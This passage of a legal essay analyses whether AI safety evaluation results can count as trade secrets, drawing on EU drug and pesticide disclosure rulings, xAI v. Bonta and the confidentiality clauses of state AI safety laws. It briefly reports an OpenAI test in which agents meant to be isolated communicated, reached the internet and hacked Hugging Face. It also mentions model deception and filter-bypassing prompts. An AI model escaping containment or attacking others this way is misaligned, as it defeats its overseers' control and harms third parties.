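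The EMA suspended most of this publishing in 2018 because of its move from London to Amsterdam after the Brexit vote. The agency resumed publishing in September 2023, starting with new active substances. Since April 2025, according to Kirkegaard (2025), the policy has also covered major extensions of a drug's use and applications that failed or that companies withdrew. The FDA did not begin publishing its letters about such applications until five months later.

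Some material is still unavailable. The agency's relaunch plan, presented in Quigley (2024), *Clinical Data Publication (Policy 0070) relaunch*, excluded generics and biosimilars (near-copies of biological drugs). The policy also includes plans to publish data on individual patients, but Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* suggests this is unlikely to happen soon.

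### What PTC and MSD had to prove

Because AbbVie settled, the courts did not rule on whether trial reports were confidential until two later cases. The first concerned Translarna, a drug made by PTC Therapeutics that, like Exondys 51, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In July 2015 another pharmaceutical company asked the EMA for the report on Translarna's main trial. PTC claimed that the entire report was confidential and refused to mark individual passages, so the agency made its own redactions and decided to release the rest. In the second case, MSD Animal Health and Intervet tried to stop the release of three toxicity studies on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs and cats. Both sets of documents stayed secret until the General Court ruled in February 2018.

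PTC's main argument was that trial reports should enjoy a general presumption of confidentiality. EU courts sometimes allow an institution to presume that releasing a whole category of documents would do harm, without examining each one. The General Court refused to recognize such a presumption here, for these reasons:

- In the cases where courts had accepted a presumption, the documents belonged to the file of an ongoing proceeding. The EMA had approved Translarna a year before the request.
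- In some of those cases, such as cartel investigations, specific laws restricted who could see the file. EU drug law contains no such restriction and expressly applies the access regulation.
- PTC pointed out that drug law lists certain documents that the EMA must publish, and inferred that the rest were confidential. The court read the list as a minimum.
- The work of redacting reports line by line was not a reason to keep them secret.

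The EPA had claimed the same burden in the 1970s, and an American court had also rejected that argument, but in that case the extra work protected the companies. The second reason may not apply to every industry, because a sector's own law can favor confidentiality. The EU AI Act, for example, has an article on it.

PTC also argued that the report would give competitors a "road map" for getting a similar drug approved. The court found that PTC had not shown anything novel in its methods, which followed published guidelines. A competitor would still have to run its own trials. The EMA had removed the passages most useful to a competitor, including batch numbers, details of materials and equipment, exploratory tests, the method for measuring the drug's concentration, and discussions with the FDA about the trial's design.

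PTC also argued that the report as a whole was worth more than its parts taken separately. The court found this too vague, especially since the agency's public assessment of the drug already contained some of the data. The argument might have done better in the United States, where a compilation can be a trade secret even if parts of it are public.

The Court of Justice dismissed both appeals in January 2020. According to its press release, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), an agency may use a general presumption where one exists but never has to. Before the agency decides, a company that objects to disclosure must explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data and how disclosure would foreseeably harm the company. PTC had not done this, and the witness statements that came after the decision were too late.

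The court did correct the General Court on one point, holding that the harm to commercial interests does not have to be "serious", as The IPKat's *The right of the public to access documents* (2020) explains. The outcome had been in some doubt. Advocate General Hogan, who advised the court, had sided with the companies on commercial harm, in an opinion that surprised many observers, according to Bore's *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* (2020). The cep paper *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* criticizes the court for recognizing the risk of misuse but not acting on it.

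These rulings depended a good deal on what the companies failed to prove, so a company that objected passage by passage, with evidence, might keep more of a report secret. The General Court also did not have to weigh secrecy against public health, because it found nothing confidential in what the EMA planned to release. The Ombudsman wrote that public health "should always trump commercial interests", but that view does not bind the courts.

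### Pesticides and the emissions rule

For pesticides, EU lawmakers did much of this weighing in advance. Under a 2006 regulation on environmental information, there is always an overriding public interest in disclosing information that relates to emissions into the environment, so an EU body can't withhold it to protect commercial interests. A 2003 directive has a similar rule for national authorities. Pesticide makers and the European Commission wanted a narrow definition of "emissions", because farmers release pesticides into the environment on purpose.

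The Court of Justice decided two cases on the question on November 23, 2016. In *Bayer CropScience*, a Dutch foundation for bees asked for studies on the insecticide imidacloprid. The court held that emissions include the foreseeable release of a pesticide under normal or realistic conditions of use, and that the rule also covers information about the effects of that release, including field studies. The rule does not cover tests that assume unrealistically high doses.

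In the other case, Greenpeace Nederland and the Pesticide Action Network had asked the Commission for documents on the approval of glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. The Commission argued that only releases from installations such as factories counted as emissions. The court rejected that, but it also said that a sufficiently direct link to emissions was not enough to bring information under the emissions rule, because almost any information about a pesticide could then qualify. It sent the case back to the General Court, which in 2018 let the Commission withhold the disputed details on impurities and the composition of tested batches.

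The rule proved much more useful for safety studies. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) thought it unlikely to cause cancer. The researcher Anthony Tweedie asked EFSA for two toxicity studies behind the safe-intake limit for glyphosate, and four members of the European Parliament, including Heidi Hautala, asked for the methods and results of unpublished cancer studies. EFSA refused both requests. In March 2019, the General Court annulled the refusals in *Tweedie* and *Hautala*. It reasoned that a pesticide's active substance will foreseeably reach the environment when people use the product, and that the public has a right to know what farmers release and how it may affect people.

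Later that year the EU adopted a regulation that made such requests largely unnecessary. Since March 2021, EFSA has published the studies supporting an application early in its review, so outsiders can comment before EFSA reaches a conclusion. A company can ask EFSA to withhold only certain kinds of information, such as manufacturing processes and commercial links with suppliers, and must show that disclosure could significantly harm it.

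### Why the old secrecy did not become a right

In the terms the Supreme Court used in *Monsanto*, EU law had contained a reservation since 2001. The law protected commercial interests unless an overriding public interest justified disclosure, and officials had to justify each refusal. The EMA habitually refused requests, but this practice had no legislative promise behind it.

The courts have not fully tested this explanation. AbbVie's reports dated from 2007 or earlier, when the EMA still kept such data confidential, so AbbVie had a good argument that it had relied on the old policy, but it settled before the court could rule. PTC applied for approval in October 2012, nearly two years after the policy changed, and would have found it harder to claim that disclosure surprised it. In AbbVie's case, the EMA argued that companies had known since November 2010 that their studies were not confidential.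 The General Court (2013) did not accept this as a reason to keep industry associations out of the case, but did not rule on whether such notice defeats a company's expectations.

Companies could also argue from Article 17 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects property, including intellectual property, and requires fair compensation when someone loses it in the public interest. In the drug cases they relied mainly on the access regulation and TRIPS, and sometimes on the Charter's right to private life. A property argument would have faced an obstacle that Monsanto didn't, because the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets was not meant to create exclusive rights in secret know-how and leaves intact the rules that let EU bodies disclose information from companies.

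Data exclusivity made secrecy less important to the companies. For a set period, usually eight years for a new drug, no one can use the original company's trials to get a generic approved, even if the reports are public. American law gives pesticide makers a comparable period of exclusive use. Because Translarna treats a rare disease, it also had ten years of market exclusivity, which, with a few exceptions, keeps similar products off the market. The General Court relied on both protections in *PTC*, where a competitor could read the report but couldn't submit PTC's data as its own.

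Exclusivity in the EU does not stop a competitor from using a published report to seek approval in a country with weaker rules. PTC raised this risk, but the General Court found that it had offered no specific evidence of it. The court added that withholding all studies for this reason would deprive the public of its right to information about authorized drugs. The 1978 American pesticide law dealt with the same risk by restricting who could receive the data.

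Companies also lack a close equivalent to the Tucker Act claim that Monsanto could bring. They can ask the EU courts to annul a decision to disclose, but to get damages they normally have to show a sufficiently serious breach of EU law. In *FIAMM* (2008), a case about trade sanctions, the Court of Justice held that EU law did not make the EU liable for lawful legislation. It left open a narrow possible exception for laws that intolerably damage the very substance of a property right, perhaps because they provide no compensation. A disclosure law that provided data exclusivity and allowed redaction of manufacturing secrets would be unlikely to fall within that exception. EU legislators have therefore had much less reason than American ones to worry about the cost of disclosing old files.

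## Which AI evaluation results could count as trade secrets

The drug companies in the European cases lost largely because they could not show which passages of a trial report would help a competitor. An American company that brings a takings claim must make a similar showing at the outset, because without a trade secret it has no property for the government to take. Hattingh's first premise, that some evaluation results are trade secrets, is too general to judge as a whole, because an evaluation contains several kinds of information that differ a good deal in how secret they are and how much a rival would gain from them.

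Hattingh's rule of thumb in the essay on xAI is that companies can more easily claim trade secrecy for "nuts and bolts" details, such as manufacturing instructions, than for general facts, which reveal less that a competitor could copy.

### Taking an evaluation apart

Suppose a developer tests whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff write test questions, work out how to get the model's best answers, and record the scores. They may discover an unexpected ability. They build a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and log the cases where it fails. Finally, they write down how risky they think the model is.

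The strongest trade secret here is probably the method for drawing out a model's full ability, known as elicitation. A model can look harmless until testers find the right instructions, tools or extra training. A company that can get more out of a model can also sell a better product, so a rival would want the method for commercial reasons. An example is Hattingh's hypothetical testing procedure, which a competitor could rebuild from its basic idea. Techniques that everybody in the field already uses would not qualify.

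Developers often keep test questions secret too, mostly so that the test keeps working. If the questions end up in the next model's training data, that model may have memorized the answers, and its score means little. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it has nothing to do with competitors. A rival might still save money by using well-made questions to find weaknesses in its own model, so a trade secret claim over an expensive private test is plausible, but a public benchmark can't support one.

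Scores are harder to claim as trade secrets because developers publish so many of them in their system cards. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief in the xAI case, cites such cards from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. xAI says in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that it publishes model cards to earn customers' trust. It mentions tests for political bias and for how a model responds when asked for a wrong answer.

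Outsiders can also run their own tests on any model they can access, so a score on a released model has little trade secret protection even if the company never publishes it. Scores are secret if they come from a version without safeguards, which the public can't use, or from earlier versions that the company abandoned. But a rival would learn from these scores how good the model was but very little about how to build it. The detailed logs are more valuable, since they may show which training changes worked and which failed.

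A finding that an unreleased model can do something new is secret, and rivals would like to know it because it shows that a line of research works. The trade secret claim would usually end soon, when the company announces the ability or customers discover it.

A safeguard design that blocks dangerous requests without getting in the way of ordinary customers could well be a trade secret, because a rival that copied it would avoid paying to develop its own. Records of the safeguard's failures have a weaker claim. Competitors can learn something from them, but most of the damage from publishing them would come from customers reading them, and under *Monsanto* that loss doesn't count. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of the lens implant reports. Incident logs may also contain users' private conversations, which is a good reason to remove those passages, but users' privacy gives the company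 no property right.

A developer's overall judgment of a model's risk is the evaluation result least likely to count as a trade secret. Developers publish it because they want people to read it, and a rival gains almost nothing from learning that another company thinks its model is safe enough to release.

A developer could answer that the combination of information is itself the secret. xAI makes this argument about training data, citing a California decision that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. That is a fair statement of the law. It would help a developer withhold a single document containing every method and result in its testing program, but it would help much less against a law that requires only scores and conclusions.

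### Secrets kept for security

Some evaluation results should not be published, whether or not they are trade secrets. Prompts that get past a bioweapons filter would help an attacker, and so would test questions that contain dangerous technical detail.

The code to the sauce maker's burglar alarm is a secret of this kind. Knowing it would not help a rival sell more sauce. Keeping it secret is valuable because it keeps burglars out, which is not the competitive advantage that *Monsanto* protects. The federal definition leaves a little room for argument, because it refers to other people who could profit from the information, and a criminal might.

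Legislators can exempt dangerous details from disclosure as a matter of security policy, then narrow the exemption later or end it once the company has fixed the weakness. The company would have trouble arguing that this took anything from its business. If the company claims the details as its property, however, that claim doesn't end when the danger has passed.

Companies have a reason to blur the line between security and trade secrets. AB 2013, California's training-data law, exempts systems that developers use only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defense. xAI cited these exemptions in a footnote as proof that California "recognizes this information as valuable". The more natural reading is that legislators did not want to publish facts about defense systems. Companies could make the same argument years later about a security exemption in an early AI safety law, especially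 if the law puts security and trade secrets in one clause.

### What Anthropic redacted and what OpenAI gave away

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying publication could accelerate other developers.

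That reason comes close to the legal definition of a trade secret. If the evidence would speed up rivals, it has economic value because they don't have it. Showing it to METR would not have ended the secrecy if METR had a duty to keep it confidential. Anthropic's power to redact the report suggests that METR had this duty. These passages are probably the best real candidates for the first premise, and they are also the evidence an outsider would most want to see.

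But Anthropic's reason also works as a safety argument. A company may believe that a faster race leaves less time to make models safe, and may withhold evidence for that reason even if it would gain nothing commercially. Outsiders can't tell from a redacted passage which motive the company had, and no court has reviewed these redactions. Some of what Anthropic withheld earlier in the year seems to have a much weaker claim to trade secret protection. For example, it is hard to see how a rival would profit from the questions in the internal staff survey that METR criticized in May.

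Seventeen days after METR's assessment, OpenAI published its own record of pretraining loss in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how well a base model, one that has not yet had its later training, predicts text it has never seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Before the post, OpenAI had a decent claim that the record was a trade secret. METR calculated from OpenAI's numbers that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, and a competitor could have used that information to decide how much to spend on pretraining.

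OpenAI can no longer claim those numbers as trade secrets, whatever a later law requires. It can still claim the methods that produced the improvement, as long as the post did not reveal them. Other developers' loss records also remain secret, since one owner can't give away another's secret. But those developers would find it harder to persuade a judge that publishing such a record is ruinous when a leading rival did so voluntarily. They could reply that companies sometimes give up valuable secrets to impress investors or recruits.

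### California's training-data law and xAI's claims

The court in *xAI v. Bonta* has considered a similar argument about what competitors publish. The case concerns training data rather than evaluation results, but it is the most direct test so far of how a judge treats an AI developer's claim that a disclosure law takes its trade secrets.

California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and the duty to publish began on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or for money. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the list. It includes:

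- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the number and types of data points, with ranges allowed for the number;
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose;
- when the developer collected the data and first used them;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated.

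The law covers models released since January 1, 2022, more than two years before it passed. It does not specify how detailed the summary must be, and xAI complained that it could not tell whether the state wanted 100 words or 100 pages. The law also sets no penalties, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expected the attorney general to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

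xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and the next day posted a short disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it during the case. It claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. As evidence of secrecy, it described confidentiality agreements, need-to-know access that expires and simulated security breaches.

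xAI first pleaded a per se taking. It argued that the right to exclude others is the core of a trade secret, so a law that forces publication appropriates the property, just as the union organizers' right of entry did in *Cedar Point*. The theory had poor prospects in a California federal court, because the Ninth Circuit had declined to apply a per se rule to trade secrets in the Oregon drug-price case five months earlier. Hattingh adds that the theory fits badly because publication destroys the secret without transferring it to anyone, and that xAI would have to show more than that a summary gives clues to its secrets. xAI may have been thinking of a later appeal, since it reserved the right to ask the Supreme Court to overrule *Penn Central*.

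xAI's regulatory takings claim used the three *Penn Central* factors. xAI began developing models in the spring of 2023, before legislators introduced AB 2013, and said it had relied on state and federal trade secret law. It said disclosure would let rivals fill the gaps in their own data. For the third factor, the character of the government's action, it pointed out that AB 2013 gives companies no way to mark information as confidential and doesn't require officials to decide case by case whether the public needs the information. The Oregon law has both of these protections, so this is probably xAI's best argument for treating the two laws differently.

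The law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI less than its motion suggests. xAI was not yet a developer in 2022, and it released only Grok-1 (November 2023) and Grok-2 (August 2024) before the governor signed the law. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, when it knew what California would require. If a court divided the claim by date, as the Supreme Court did in *Monsanto*, xAI could plausibly claim surprise only over data it had developed before the law, though some of that data may also have gone into later models. California's argument that developers accept disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state is also weaker for the two early models because, as Hattingh notes, a company can't go back and stay out of the market.

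Hattingh still doubts that xAI's expectation was reasonable. California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware, menstrual products and pesticides, and no tradition protects summaries of AI training data. A company that entered a field with almost no rules should have expected new ones.

### The March ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI did establish standing, the right to bring the case. It had disclosed a little and clearly did not want to disclose more, and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

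Bernal found the takings claim too abstract. Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, quote his acknowledgment that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". But xAI had not said that it used datasets nobody else had, that its collection was unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It conceded in its complaint that AI companies' datasets overlap. In its motion, xAI tried to show why sources matter by noting that a developer *might* collect legal documents from a less obvious website than the courts' own, but it did not say it had done so itself.

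This early ruling concerned how xAI had presented its case, and the company can return with specifics. It leaves open how a court would judge xAI's expectations if the secrets were real. But the demand for specifics would apply equally to evaluation results. To defeat a disclosure law, a developer would have to identify its testing method and explain how it differs from what others do, not just claim that testing methods are valuable in general. Courts can let it do so in sealed documents. A developer with an unusual elicitation technique could probably meet this requirement, but one that wants to hide a list of incidents probably couldn't.

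OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries of their training data, and OpenAI's was particularly general. Sokhansanj argued that if California accepts these summaries as sufficient, xAI would have to show that disclosing the same level of detail would harm it in a way it did not harm its competitors. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary as a list of broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A rival would learn very little from that list. Hattingh similarly argues that a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing a clever rule for doing so.

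The speech claim came closer to succeeding. AB 2013 makes developers address the public themselves, whereas Oregon's drug companies report to the state, which publishes the information. Under the Oregon decision, courts generally apply strict scrutiny to direct disclosure requirements unless the disclosure is commercial speech. Bernal thought AB 2013 likely did concern commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI models, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of the summaries, according to the Volokh Conspiracy. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on speech after a fuller hearing, since the evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more than it needs to.

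That reasoning may not fully apply to safety tests. A customer comparing chatbots may want to know what data went into them. Results from tests of bioweapons risk matter mostly to people who will never buy the product, so a court might be less willing to treat them as commercial speech, although the public interest in them is much stronger.

xAI's own arguments would make it awkward for the company to resist such a law. It told the court that AB 2013 does not require developers to warn the public of dangers, and that reports from developers or outside testers are far more useful to consumers than facts about data. California could quote both statements in defense of a law that requires evaluation results.

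### The appeal

xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March. It has also filed a brief asking the Supreme Court to take the Oregon case, xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). On appeal it still presses the takings claim. California answers that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. According to Popular AI, xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

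Outside groups filed most of their briefs supporting California on July 22. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, asks for the lenient test that courts apply to purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures. The Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), also asks for a relaxed standard for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. Both briefs focus on speech.

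In a joint filing, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, a scientific association and several AI researchers argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). One reason they gave is that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, which makes a model's score misleading because the model was trained on the test questions. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) adds that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so. Disclosing a score may therefore not be enough, because interpreting it depends on information that a developer has a stronger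 claim to keep secret.

Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, expects California to win. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes a broad ruling on speech as the larger risk, because it could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. A ruling for xAI on takings or vagueness would probably threaten them less. A speech claim doesn't depend on secrecy, so it could succeed against a law requiring disclosure of evaluation results even if none of them were trade secrets and legislators had never promised confidentiality.

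Another Ninth Circuit ruling in November 2026 shows that the court may treat parts of a disclosure law differently. It let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges divided an AI safety law in a similar way, a requirement to disclose measured test results might survive more easily than a requirement to publish a statement of overall risk, which has the weakest trade secret claim of all.

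The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28. The trial court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over, but developers must meanwhile keep posting their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary protection, so a ruling in its favor might not settle whether its datasets are trade secrets.

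## What current AI rules and agreements promise about confidentiality

xAI could not claim that California had broken a promise of secrecy in AB 2013, because the state never made one. The rules on AI safety do contain assurances, though they vary a good deal in strength. The three categories from *Monsanto*, promise, silence and reservation, are harder to apply to AI than to pesticides, because developers submit rather little to any government and keep most of their evaluation results themselves. As of December 2026, the main rules and agreements sort roughly like this:

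| Rule or agreement | Submitted data | Retained data |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Promise for summaries of internal-use risk; weaker protection for incident reports | Permission to redact; silence on later law |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with wider sharing between agencies | Permission to redact; reservation of further publication rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus protection for audit papers | Permission to redact; silence on later law |
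| EU AI Act and code of practice | Promise, with exceptions | Permission to leave out commercial details; silence on later law |
| US federal testing | Unclear, because the 2026 framework is secret | Silence |
| Contracts with evaluators | None submitted to government | Private promises that do not bind legislators |

### California's permission to redact

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The main duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report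 summarizing their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The report can be part of a system card.

A developer may make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

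Hattingh objected that the draft bills had no procedure for testing a redaction. The final law partly meets this objection. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, and a document with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. The main evidence in such a case would be the unredacted text the developer retained, but no official has express power to request that text before suing. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

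California's redaction clause is a much weaker assurance than the pesticide guarantee of 1972, which bound officials who held the companies' data. The clause only tells a developer what it may leave out of documents that it publishes "to comply with this section". The state never receives the missing passages, so it has nothing to keep confidential. The exception covers only those published documents, and the state has not promised that it will never ask for the omitted information.

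Another provision makes the duties in SB 53 cumulative with duties under other laws, which fits this reading. The same provision preserves rights and remedies under existing law. A developer could correctly argue that this leaves its trade secret rights as strong as before, but the provision doesn't strengthen them.

A developer has two better arguments, one of them based on how the bill passed. The committee's analysis lists changes the bill's sponsors made to answer opponents, and it quotes the bill author's statement that developers publish their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". A developer could argue that secrecy was part of a settlement it relied on. Under *Monsanto*, however, the assurance has to be explicit and in the law itself, and the committee's analysis is not law and does not guarantee confidentiality.

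The other argument is more serious and doesn't depend on a promise. In the tobacco case, Judge Torruella based the companies' expectations on the whole legal tradition, including laws that had stopped short of publishing full recipes. Three states have now enacted almost identical redaction clauses within a year. None of them contains a promise about later law, but together they are the sort of evidence Torruella used. That evidence is still weak compared with a tradition that Massachusetts traced to 1868, though it will get stronger if legislators copy the clause for another decade. California's older law also weakens this argument, because its Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to reveal it in court only if the refusal would not conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice.

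The five-year retention period could matter more in practice than any of this. A developer that redacted a passage in January 2026 can apparently destroy the original in early 2031. If legislators pass a stronger disclosure law after that, it may entitle them to text that no longer exists.

### What California holds in its own files

Developers also run models they have not released. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, gives an example from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate, got access to the internet and worked together to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

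SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The office must provide a way to submit these summaries "confidentially" and take all necessary precautions to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to the federal Freedom of Information Act.

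This part of SB 53 comes closest to the 1972 guarantee. It concerns documents that officials hold, and it uses the word "confidentially" in addressing the companies that submit them. The majority in *Monsanto* gave no weight to the Trade Secrets Act, which only governed the conduct of federal employees. A court could treat California's need-to-know rule the same way if it stood alone, but probably not when it is combined with a confidential channel built for developers.

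The promise is still narrower than the one Monsanto had. Developers do not mark trade secrets, get no notice before a release, and have no special route to court. An exemption from the Public Records Act generally lets an agency refuse a request without forbidding it to publish the records, so most of the protection has to come from the need-to-know rule.

The Legislature's stated reason for secrecy also does not help companies. California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any limit on public access to government records, and SB 53's justification is that publishing the reports might endanger people or interfere with the response to an incident. It does not mention competition. A later legislature could reasonably conclude that a summary from 2026 no longer threatened anyone in 2031, and release it without contradicting the 2025 Legislature's reason.

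The bill's history does favor the companies. According to the committee, late amendments took assessments of internal-use risk out of the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. Legislators therefore considered publication and chose secrecy, much as the joint committee of Congress did in 1972 when it removed the public-health exception. A lawyer advising California should probably assume that a court would find an explicit assurance for these summaries. The assurance may not be worth much, because a summary of how risky a developer thinks its models are is unlikely to be a trade secret. The more valuable material, such as test methods and logs, never goes to the state.

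Incident reports have less protection. A developer has fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, including injuries caused by loss of control of a model and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. These reports are also exempt from public records requests, but the need-to-know rule doesn't cover them. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

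That power to pass on reports doesn't cover the summaries of internal-use risk, which suggests that the promise of confidentiality is stronger for the summaries. A company that reports an incident knows that the report may pass through several governments and that, from 2027, the state will publish anonymized totals each year, without trade secrets. It has been told less about whether the full report could become public. An exemption from records requests gives it some reason to expect secrecy, but a court would have to decide whether the exemption is explicit enough.

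California may also never receive some of the reports. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule as an adequate substitute, and a developer may then report under that rule instead. That report's confidentiality would depend on federal law, including Exemption 4 and any assurance the federal agency gave.

### New York reserves the power to ask for more

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes it as closer to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follows California's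 almost word for word, including the five-year period.

The rules for handling submitted data are a little looser than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must take "all reasonable precautions" to protect the summaries of internal-use risk, while California requires all necessary ones. The office may send both incident reports and these summaries to other government bodies, and it "may consider" the risk to trade secrets when it does. California officials must consider that risk, and they have no similar power to share the summaries.

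Narayan proposes using this power to share reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have, which would help states without reporting laws of their own. But New York's exemption protects a shared report from disclosure only under New York's public records law. To withhold the report from a requester, the receiving state would need its own exemption or an agreement that works as one. Without either, a developer might not be able to rely on New York's promise of confidentiality once its report is shared.

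New York's exemption for the summaries also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports of internal-use risk that developers make under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The corresponding cross-reference in California's law is correct, so New York's drafters probably copied the sentence without changing the section number. A court would most likely treat this as a slip. Until one does, a journalist who requested the summaries could argue that no special exemption covers them, and the state would have to rely on the confidential channel and the general exceptions in its records law.

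The most important difference from California's law is in section 1429, which lets the new office write regulations to implement the act. Where this would help safety and transparency, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information about what happened after an incident. Developers will therefore know, from the first day the law applies to them, that New York may later require them to publish more. No other provision in the three state laws comes as close to reserving the power to require disclosure later.

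Section 1429 is not a very strong reservation of the power to require disclosure later, because it does not mention trade secrets and any new rule has to be consistent with the act's purpose. A developer could argue that the redaction clause shows how the Legislature wanted trade secrets treated. The office could answer that the clause covers documents a developer publishes to comply with section 1421. A publication rule under section 1429 would include a right to redact only if the office wrote one in. Oregon's drug-price law is a better model, since its public-interest exception expressly covers trade secrets.

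New York's timing is good, however, because its reservation takes effect together with the duty to report. The pesticide law promised confidentiality for six years before Congress replaced that promise with a reservation, and Monsanto's only surviving claim came from those years.

The state has barely begun to build the office that holds this power. It announced the office's first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November it had opened registration for large developers, who have to register by January 1, and the attorney general had created a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Registration matters to the takings question because no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York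 without a current disclosure statement on file. This brings New York nearer than California to the licensing system that helped the government in *Monsanto*. But a company registers by giving its name, addresses, owners and contacts and paying its share of the costs, and the office doesn't decide whether its models are safe enough to sell.

### Illinois and the auditor who sees everything

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* has the familiar redaction clause and a confidential channel for summaries of internal-use risk. It also newly requires large developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audits start on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier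 AI* (2026). California's legislators had planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped them from SB 53 to satisfy opponents.

The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. In return, the developer can bar the auditor from taking notes or copies, require it to read documents on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality. The developer then publishes the auditor's report with redactions and sends the same redacted version to the state. Officials who ask for access to the report also get a redacted version.

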